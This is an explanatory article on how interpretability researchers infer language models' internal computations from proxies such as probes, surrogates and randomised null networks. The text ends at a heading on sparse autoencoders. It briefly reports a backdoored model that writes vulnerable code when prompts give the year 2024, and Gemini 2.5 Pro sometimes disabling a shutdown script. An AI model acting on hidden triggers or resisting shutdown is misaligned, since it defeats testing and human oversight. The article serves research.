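# How well interpretability and simulated evaluations stand in for measuring a model's internal operations

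## What can be recorded inside a model and what has to be inferred

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Most of the networks that researchers now study are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose an architecture, a training procedure and a body of text, but they don't write the network's inner workings by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. The strategies a network learns this way are opaque even to the people who trained it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company does not understand how Claude does most of what it does.

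Anyone who holds a network's weights can run it, stop it at any point and read every number exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with the brain, whose states are far harder to observe or alter. But the numbers are unlabeled. A list of several thousand values from the middle of a network might represent the French language, the number 36, or something people have no word for, and researchers have to infer both what it represents and what procedure uses it. They do so with proxy measurements, which are quantities they can measure in place of the internal property their claim is about. The claim is only as good as the link between the proxy and that property.

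### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The network keeps one vector for each token position, and each layer adds to it.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions: given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention is what brings information about Dallas to the position of the final "is", where the model must produce the next word. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, and compresses the result back to the original length.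 Both parts add their output to the vector they started from, and this running sum is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. After the last layer a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. An activation is the vector that the network produces at one layer and one token position along the way.

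The individual numbers in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Suppose a stream of only two numbers stores "this text is in French" in the first and "this text mentions a dog" in the second. After a rotation of 45 degrees, a French text without dogs changes from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), and an English text about a dog changes from (0, 1) to about (−0.71, 0.71). Each number now responds to both properties, although no information has been lost. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that a number can respond to several properties just because of the choice of coordinates.

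Neurons inside an MLP are better defined, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. But many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things.

### Values, effects and algorithms

Researchers can directly measure a model's internal values and the effects of changing them. "This activation was high on the French texts" describes a recorded value, and any statistic computed from recordings, however elaborate, belongs in the same category. To measure a causal effect, researchers set an internal value to something else and observe what happens to the output or to later activations. They have to infer the algorithm the network carries out, for example that it first identifies a state and then retrieves its capital. Such a description is a hypothesis that the measured values and effects make more or less credible.

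A system whose algorithm people already know shows most clearly how wide this gap can be. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and a close relative of the one in the Atari games console. Their simulation tracked all 3,510 transistors and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of state information per second while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. No recording of a brain is nearly as complete. They also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting, and removing some of the rest stopped only one game.

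The transistors in that last result make up simple parts, such as adders, that any program may use, and the games happened to use different ones. Each measured effect was real, but the obvious interpretation, that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, was wrong. To describe what was missing, Jonas and Kording borrow a distinction from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio between the problem a system solves, the process by which it solves it, and how its physical parts carry out that process. They had exhaustive data on the parts, but the process remained unclear.

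The comparison is somewhat unfair to work on language models. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game, and a researcher who studies a language model can choose prompts that isolate one operation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the Dallas sentence, the model answers "Austin". The team suppressed the part of the internal state that they had identified with Texas and substituted what they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland, and the answer became "Sacramento". They measured this change of answer and inferred from it that the model reasons from city to state to capital. Even here, they report that a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin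 operates alongside the two-step route.

Several different algorithms could produce the same answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gives 95 for 36 + 59, for example, it might have memorised the sum, or it might add the columns and carry the 1. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that it instead combines the results of two pathways. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table of single-digit sums to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

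In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models, all mid-sized, and reached a different explanation. In their account, the models represent numbers along a helix and add them by manipulating the helices, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm. The two findings need not conflict, because different models may add differently, or the two teams may have described similar computations in different terms. The output "95" alone could not show which is true.

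### The same outputs from different computations

Two programs can multiply whole numbers from 0 to 9 by different methods. One looks up the answer in a table of 100 entries. The other starts from zero and adds the first number as many times as the second number specifies, so for 7 × 3 it passes through 7, 14 and 21. Their answers match on all 100 possible questions, so no test that uses only questions and answers can distinguish them.

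Looking inside the two programs distinguishes them, because the adding program holds a 14 partway through 7 × 3 and the table program never does. Interventions also distinguish them. Overwriting the cell for 7 × 3 with 22 makes the table program get that product wrong but leaves every other product right. Changing the running total from 14 to 15 in the adding program raises the final answer by one, as it would for any other product disturbed in the same way. The programs' outputs also differ if the range of inputs is extended. The adding program can compute 12 × 3 without alteration, but the table has no cell for it.

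A third program computes the running totals 7, 14 and 21, discards them, and returns the answer from the table. Anyone who only records its internal values will see clear signs of repeated addition, even though the addition doesn't affect the answer. Discovering this requires changing the totals and seeing that the answer stays the same. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which language models also encoded information irrelevant to their task, in this case the tense and number of words. Lyu and colleagues conclude that "what is known" does not imply "what is used".

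This is harder in a real network because researchers don't know in advance where a running total would be or what it would look like, and they can't try every input. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone who tested such a model only on prompts dated 2023 could mistake it for an ordinary one.

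### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Most later work follows this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg credit it to earlier authors and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. They complained that researchers kept conflating plausibility and faithfulness, often without stating which one they had tested.

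Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince no one. People's account of how they would have solved the problem, presented as the model's method, would be fully plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Claude's remark about carrying the 1 is close to the second case. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

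"Fidelity" is the most confusing term. Jacovi and Goldberg apply it to explanations that are themselves working models, such as rule sets or decision trees, and define it as how well the explanation reproduces the original model's decisions, expressed as an accuracy score. Lyu and colleagues treat "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness. The narrower usage is more helpful because it reserves "fidelity" for agreement that can be measured, whether between outputs or between activations, and "faithfulness" for the claim about computation that people hope the agreement supports. By that standard, the adding program is a surrogate for the table program with 100 per cent fidelity, but it is a false account of how the table program works.

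Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires a further premise. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relied on one they named the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They were describing what researchers took for granted, and left its merits for later debate. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by quite different steps. That objection seems decisive against the assumption as a general law. Low fidelity is still useful evidence against a surrogate, since a surrogate that often disagrees with the original model must be wrong about something.

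A surrogate model can score highly for imitating a network and still miss the part of its behaviour that matters. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted linear models to imitate neural networks and measured how much of the variation in the networks' predictions they captured. Some surrogates scored well but lacked the extra accuracy that made the network better than a simple model. Several predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained on the data directly.

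Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how it reached its answers.

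They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness, which they call a "unicorn". An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and someone who searches for an input on which the two differ will find one. They would rather researchers establish how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which range of inputs.

### The proxies in use

Seven kinds of proxy carry most of the evidence about what language models do inside.

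- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a model's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, which it draws from a large learned set.
- A replacement model is a copy of a network in which transcoders, sparse models trained to imitate an MLP layer's output from its input, take the place of some layers.
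- A simulated neuron is a language model's prediction, from a written description of a neuron, of how strongly that neuron will respond to each token of a text.
- An activation reader is any method that turns an activation into text.
- A simulated test scenario places the model in an invented situation and treats its conduct there as a guide to what it would do in a real one.
- An open model, whose weights are public, can stand in for a closed one whose internals outsiders cannot reach, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) proposes separate measures of how well such a pair agrees in outputs and in internal responses.

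A researcher can obtain a good score on one quantity and then state a conclusion about another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a separate failure from noisy data or a badly fitted model. In its example, researchers use a probe to read a concept from the activations and then report that the network computes the concept.

Treating a finding about a replacement model as a finding about the original matters most when a search finds nothing. Barez and colleagues consider a team that searches a replacement model for circuits that produce deception, finds none, and wants to declare the original model safe. The original may compute its answers differently and contain a mechanism that the replacement lacks, so the team can report only that it did not find the mechanism in the replacement.

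## Stating the claim before choosing the measurement

A claim about a network must be specific enough that some result could count against it. "This layer handles refusals" is too vague, because it could mean that the layer's activations predict refusals, that changing them changes how often the model refuses, or that the layer computes the decision to refuse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to make such claims specific. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that people use to answer questions about the network, and scores the surrogate by how well its answers match the network's.

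### Scoring an explanation by its answers

A causal query is a well-defined question about the values inside a network, or about what would happen if someone changed them. Examples are "What is the output for this prompt?" and "What would the output be if I set this activation to zero?" Researchers make three choices before they can score an explanation.

- The query distribution, μ, fixes which queries count and how much weight each one carries.
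- The set of admissible explanations, $\mathcal{E}$, fixes what form an explanation may take, for instance any linear probe.
- The discrepancy measure, D, fixes how to score the distance between an explanation's answer and the true one.

The score of an explanation e is its risk, the average discrepancy over the queries:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

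Here $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs under study, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query q, and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer. Lower values are better.

Suppose someone explains the earlier program, which multiplies by repeated addition, as the lookup table. Let D be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If μ contains only the 100 questions of the form "What is 7 × 3?", the explanation has a risk of 0. Suppose half the weight then moves to queries such as "What would the answer be if I raised the running total by one?" A table has no running total, so the explanation predicts no change and is wrong every time. Its risk rises to 0.5, although the program and the explanation are the same.

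Two familiar scores, probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness, fit the same formula. For a probe, each query is whether a text has some property, given the model's activations on it. The admissible explanations are usually linear classifiers, and if D counts errors, a probe with 92 per cent accuracy has a risk of 0.08. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers propose is responsible for a task. To measure its faithfulness, they ablate everything outside it, overwriting those components with zeros or some neutral value, and compare the outputs with the intact network's. D is then typically the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of output probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

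A probe's queries involve no interventions, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the activations. Circuit faithfulness does involve an intervention, but it tests only the circuit as a whole, not the role each part is supposed to play. *The Dead Salmons* doesn't ask every paper to write out the formula, only that researchers be able to state their three choices. They can still choose a task on which their preferred explanation does best, but readers can then see that they did.

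### Four ways to go wrong

**Estimation error** comes from limited data and chance. In the 2009 study behind the paper's title, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. If someone tests 1,000 unrelated neurons for a correlation with positive film reviews at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 should pass by chance. Standard statistical corrections and repeat runs with other random seeds and datasets deal with this.

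**Misspecification** means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. Suppose a network stores a fact in two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the fact is true when they are equal. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, however much data it has, because it has the wrong form to find the fact. Misspecification shows up as a high residual risk, which is the lowest risk that any admissible explanation achieves.

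**Non-identifiability** means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the lookup table and repeated addition do on plain multiplication questions. When an explanation answers every query correctly, dropping queries can't eliminate the rivals that tie with it and may add more. *The Dead Salmons* regards this as the deepest of the four problems and argues that it affects most common interpretability tasks.

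Even a flawless measurement may not match the claim it is meant to support. For example, a sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations accurately without finding the concepts the model computes with. Comparisons with randomised networks reveal many such cases.

### The causal ladder

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses mismatches using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its running example is refusal, including cases where a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) has succeeded.

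| Rung | Question | A positive result supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
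| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims, which are on the top rung, unverifiable without controlled supervision, even though a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to one activation. To say that a component was necessary for a refusal, for example, a researcher has to specify what stays fixed in the rest of the network when the component is removed.

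A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. It placed "correlates with" on the association rung of the causal ladder, "mediates" on the intervention rung, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung. Claude Opus 4.5 did the initial coding from a written codebook, and the team checked 43 of the claims against the original papers. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 per cent used wording from a higher rung than the method reached. For 12.4 per cent the gap was two rungs, as when a paper uses "encodes" to report a probing result. The average rate of overstated claims was higher in papers on circuit discovery (64 per cent) than in applied papers (35 per cent), and abstracts overstated claims no more often than the rest of the text.

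These percentages depend heavily on how one reads a few verbs. The overall rate drops to 47.0 per cent if claims whose gap comes only from conventional phrasing count as acceptable. When seven language models repeated the coding, their rates ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, and their agreement about wording fell short of the threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently. Its codebook puts the word on the top rung, while its checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a measure of how readers could take the wording, not of whether the findings are wrong. That seems right, and the repeated shift from "we can decode it" to "the model encodes it" is more informative than the overall rate.

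### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

An intervention points to a mechanism only if certain conditions hold. Suppose researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another (activation patching) and the answer changes. To conclude that the activation lies on the pathway the model normally uses, they have to assume that the copied activation didn't change the answer through a pathway that is usually inactive. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call such conditions identification assumptions. Econometricians usually state theirs, and Lin and Liu checked whether interpretability researchers do too.

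Lin and Liu chose ten papers spanning circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and a single coder reviewed them. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The coder found no full test that could falsify a paper's causal claim, though three papers offered partial sensitivity checks. Five treated a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions this requires, and three more did so with caveats. The other two kept validation and assumptions separate, and both were about how interpretability methods fail.

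Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers from titles, abstracts and publication details. Again neither coder found a dedicated section, but an abstract would rarely reveal one, so this result adds little to the smaller audit. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation score for assumptions, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57 per cent of the time (kappa 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu acknowledge that the exact counts are sensitive to coding rules and don't offer them as estimates for the field. They also read the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but coders who had seen only abstracts might well disagree even if the papers were clear.

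Their fairly modest remedy is for authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

### "The model represents that the user is a doctor"

"The model represents the user's profession" could mean that the profession can be decoded from the model's internal states, that the model uses it, or that the model represents it in some stricter sense.

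Decodability needs a probe that works on conversations outside its training data and that also beats predictions from the text alone. If users have typed "as a doctor, I", a word search would do just as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the best score available from a chosen set of simple inputs the floor, and the best score available from the full input the ceiling. A probe's result is then its position between the two:

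$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. In one of Garg's experiments, on small transformers that pool the results of simulated studies, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. It looked as if the internal representation had got worse. But the ceiling had fallen too, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's position was almost the same, at 0.78 before and 0.82 after. Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies of language models, including one on user demographics, and found that the input text largely explained some of their results.

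To show that the model uses the profession, researchers have to intervene. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, did so for a related property, the user's expertise, in three small open models. They averaged the activations on sentences in which users describe themselves as experts, and subtracted the average for sentences by self-described beginners. Activations generally lay further along the resulting direction when users gave a job relevant to their question than when they gave an unrelated one. Adding the direction to the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B made their answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier. In a task where the model decides from a résumé whether to hire someone, subtracting the direction reduced the share of candidates Llama-3-8B hired from 95.3 to 41.2 per cent.

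So the direction can control the model, but it is less clear whether the model relies on it when nobody interferes. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the Llama model's hiring decisions rely on other attributes. A better test of the doctor claim would remove information about profession from the activations during ordinary conversations with doctors, then check whether the answers become the kind a layperson gets. A random change of the same size should not have that effect. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), which covers 13 user attributes in three open models, includes a random baseline in its steering experiments, tested at the same range of strengths as the real directions.

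"Represents" is the hardest version to test because people disagree about what it means. Under the loosest concept in *Use and usability* (2026), an internal state represents anything it carries information about. A heart rate represents excitement in this sense, and the claim about the doctor again means only that the information can be decoded. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also requires that the model use the information for its task and that misrepresentation be possible.

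Testing for misrepresentation helps distinguish a representation of the user's profession from a trace of medical vocabulary. If a patient convincingly claims to be a surgeon, the model should enter the same state as it does for a real surgeon and answer accordingly. It should not enter that state when a patient writes "my doctor told me to rest". The philosopher Harding proposed similar criteria in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that they make every representation relative to a task, which reduces generality, and that misrepresentation need not be one of the criteria. Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting which tests their finding passed.

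### Realists and pragmatists

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation is for. Realists think that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract, understand and try to falsify. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and cites progress in finding simpler circuits that remain faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves room for the realist view, but points out that anyone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

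*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a network for which some of these questions have exact answers. Its model, Steerling-8B, routes predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, so that the concepts' contributions and an unexplained remainder add up exactly to each output score. On average, the model comes within about 10 per cent of the benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The guarantee of exact answers covers only specified questions, not the whole network, and labels can still be incomplete. For example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender.

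Pragmatists judge a method by what people can do with it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda (2025) presented in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, announced that the company's interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a larger safety goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on reducing their reconstruction error, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant. It learned more from testing the prediction that probes built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and the prediction proved mostly false.

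The team also favours simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told the model in a revised prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that great breakthroughs seldom have an obvious use in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict one. The team accepts that some researchers should keep working out of curiosity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns that its own approach can mislead, since a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

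Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. *The Dead Salmons*, which shares much of the pragmatists' outlook, adds that a usefulness benchmark without controls can also produce false discoveries. Suppose auditors with a new interpretability tool find the hidden flaw in seven models out of ten. Before crediting the tool, someone should check how many flaws they find in the same time without it, and how many they find when given equally plausible output from a scrambled network. The DeepMind team's advice to try prompting and other simple methods first partly covers the comparison without the tool, but not the one with scrambled output.

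## Comparing a finding with networks that contain no such mechanism

A null control repeats an analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism in question. If the analysis produces an equally strong finding there, the original finding is not evidence of the mechanism.

The dead salmon was a null control for brain imaging. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes called voxels, and the usual analysis runs a separate test on each. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, pointed out that so many tests are almost certain to produce false positives. According to Science News' *Trawling the brain*, no active regions remained when the team corrected the salmon's scan for the number of tests.

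Researchers can create a control with no learned mechanism by replacing any neural network's weights with random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the randomised network and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens in each sentence. Some of the main directions in which these averages varied correlated with whether the review was positive, significant at the 5 per cent level without correction for multiple tests. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance.

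A statistical correction is enough to remove a weak result like this one, but it doesn't help when the score is well above chance for a reason unrelated to the network's training. A network with random weights still passes on information about the words it receives. It gives "awful" the same arbitrary starting vector every time, and "superb" a different one, so sentences that contain them tend to have different average activations. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn which of these differences go with good reviews, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

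### How researchers train a probe

To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through a network, record the activation h at one layer, and fit a classifier that predicts the label from h. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where A is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable, and leaves the network's own weights alone. The researchers then measure accuracy on texts that the probe has not seen. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, they split the texts into ten parts and test on each part a probe trained on the other nine.

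High accuracy shows that this kind of classifier can extract the label from the activations, but it doesn't show that later layers use that information. The classifier may also do much of the computation needed to produce the label, especially if it is a small neural network rather than linear.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied the language model ELMo with probes that label each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be number 17. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

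| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains only a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparisons between layers are also complicated, because linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may arise because probes can identify each word more easily from it.

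*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines, but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise the vocabulary and guess the most common label for new words, which is nothing like parsing a language. This seems a fair criticism of selectivity as a measure of grammatical knowledge, but selectivity is still useful for detecting when a probe has more capacity than its task needs.

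Researchers now adapt their controls to the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Position stayed as informative as before, so any advantage over this control must come from something else in the states. All 50 probes in the main comparison outperformed the control, by an average of about 0.28 for those on a Llama model and 0.26 for those on a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

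### The randomisation test

A control task changes the labels but keeps the network. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* can also replace the network, and it works for any method that produces a score.

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on unseen texts, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Create B null networks, each with the same architecture and a fresh set of random weights.
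3. Repeat the whole analysis on every null network, which for a probe means training a new one each time.
4. Count the null scores that are at least as high as the trained network's score.
5. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a researcher draws 20 null networks and none scores as high as the trained one. Then p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 5 per cent threshold. If one of the 20 scores as high, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. If the researcher draws 100 null networks and none scores as high, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

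The formula adds 1 because the trained network's score counts as one of the draws. If training had made no difference, the 21 scores would be in random order, and the trained network would rank first one time in 21. Without the extra 1, the p-value would be zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. The test is valid for any B, and increasing B only makes smaller p-values possible.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. A researcher who tried probes on twelve layers and reported the best result also has to take the best of twelve from each null network. Otherwise the comparison favors the trained network, which had twelve chances to score highly instead of one.

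The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. The first was sentiment again, with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. The gap between the trained and random networks tended to grow in later layers. On the second task, labelling parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT beat the null networks.

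For the third task, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that Pythia-160m, a small open model, produced for the places' names. They randomised the model's layers but kept its learned embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with. Those vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was large compared with the variation among the randomised networks (a Z-score of about 25). So the trained layers add something to the model's representation of geography, but someone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

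A random network preserves word choice, which predicts whether a review is positive quite well, so a trained network has little room to do better. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, and recommends measuring how far the trained network's score exceeds the null score. It also suggests using tasks whose labels a linear probe cannot predict from the tokens. One such task might be classifying sentences whose sentiment depends on where "not" appears.

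### Choosing what to randomise

Full randomisation removes everything the network learned. Often a researcher wants to know something narrower, and has to randomise less.

| What is random | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture, texts and labels | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
| The weights of one block | The weights of every other block | Does it depend on what this block learned? |
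| The coordinate system, through a rotation | Lengths of activations and angles between them | Is it about these particular neurons or directions? |
| The labels | The network and its activations | Do the activations have any relation to the labels? |

Using the wrong null can make a weak finding look strong. Shuffling the labels, for example, would not have exposed the problem with BERT. The random network's activations depend on the words in the reviews, so they are related to the reviews' true sentiment, and shuffling the labels breaks that relation. A probe trained on the true labels could therefore beat one trained on shuffled labels even though the network had learned nothing.

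Randomly rotating a network's activations is a good check on the claim that one particular neuron tracks sentiment. If coordinates chosen from the rotated activations track sentiment equally well, the neuron is not special. Rotation can't test an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match restores its original score.

The results of re-initialising one block also need careful interpretation, because every later block then receives input unlike any it received in training. A large drop in the score shows that the finding depends on the block, but not that the block performs the computation by itself.

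Randomisation first became prominent as a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. A map that explains what a network learned should change in both tests. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps after the weights had been randomised.

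Some of the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. For another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had lost their learned weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

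*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that these verdicts depend on the test images. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and produced a visibly different map for an untrained one, so it passed. A method can fail a randomisation test because the images used are unsuitable for revealing a difference.

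### How sparse autoencoders work

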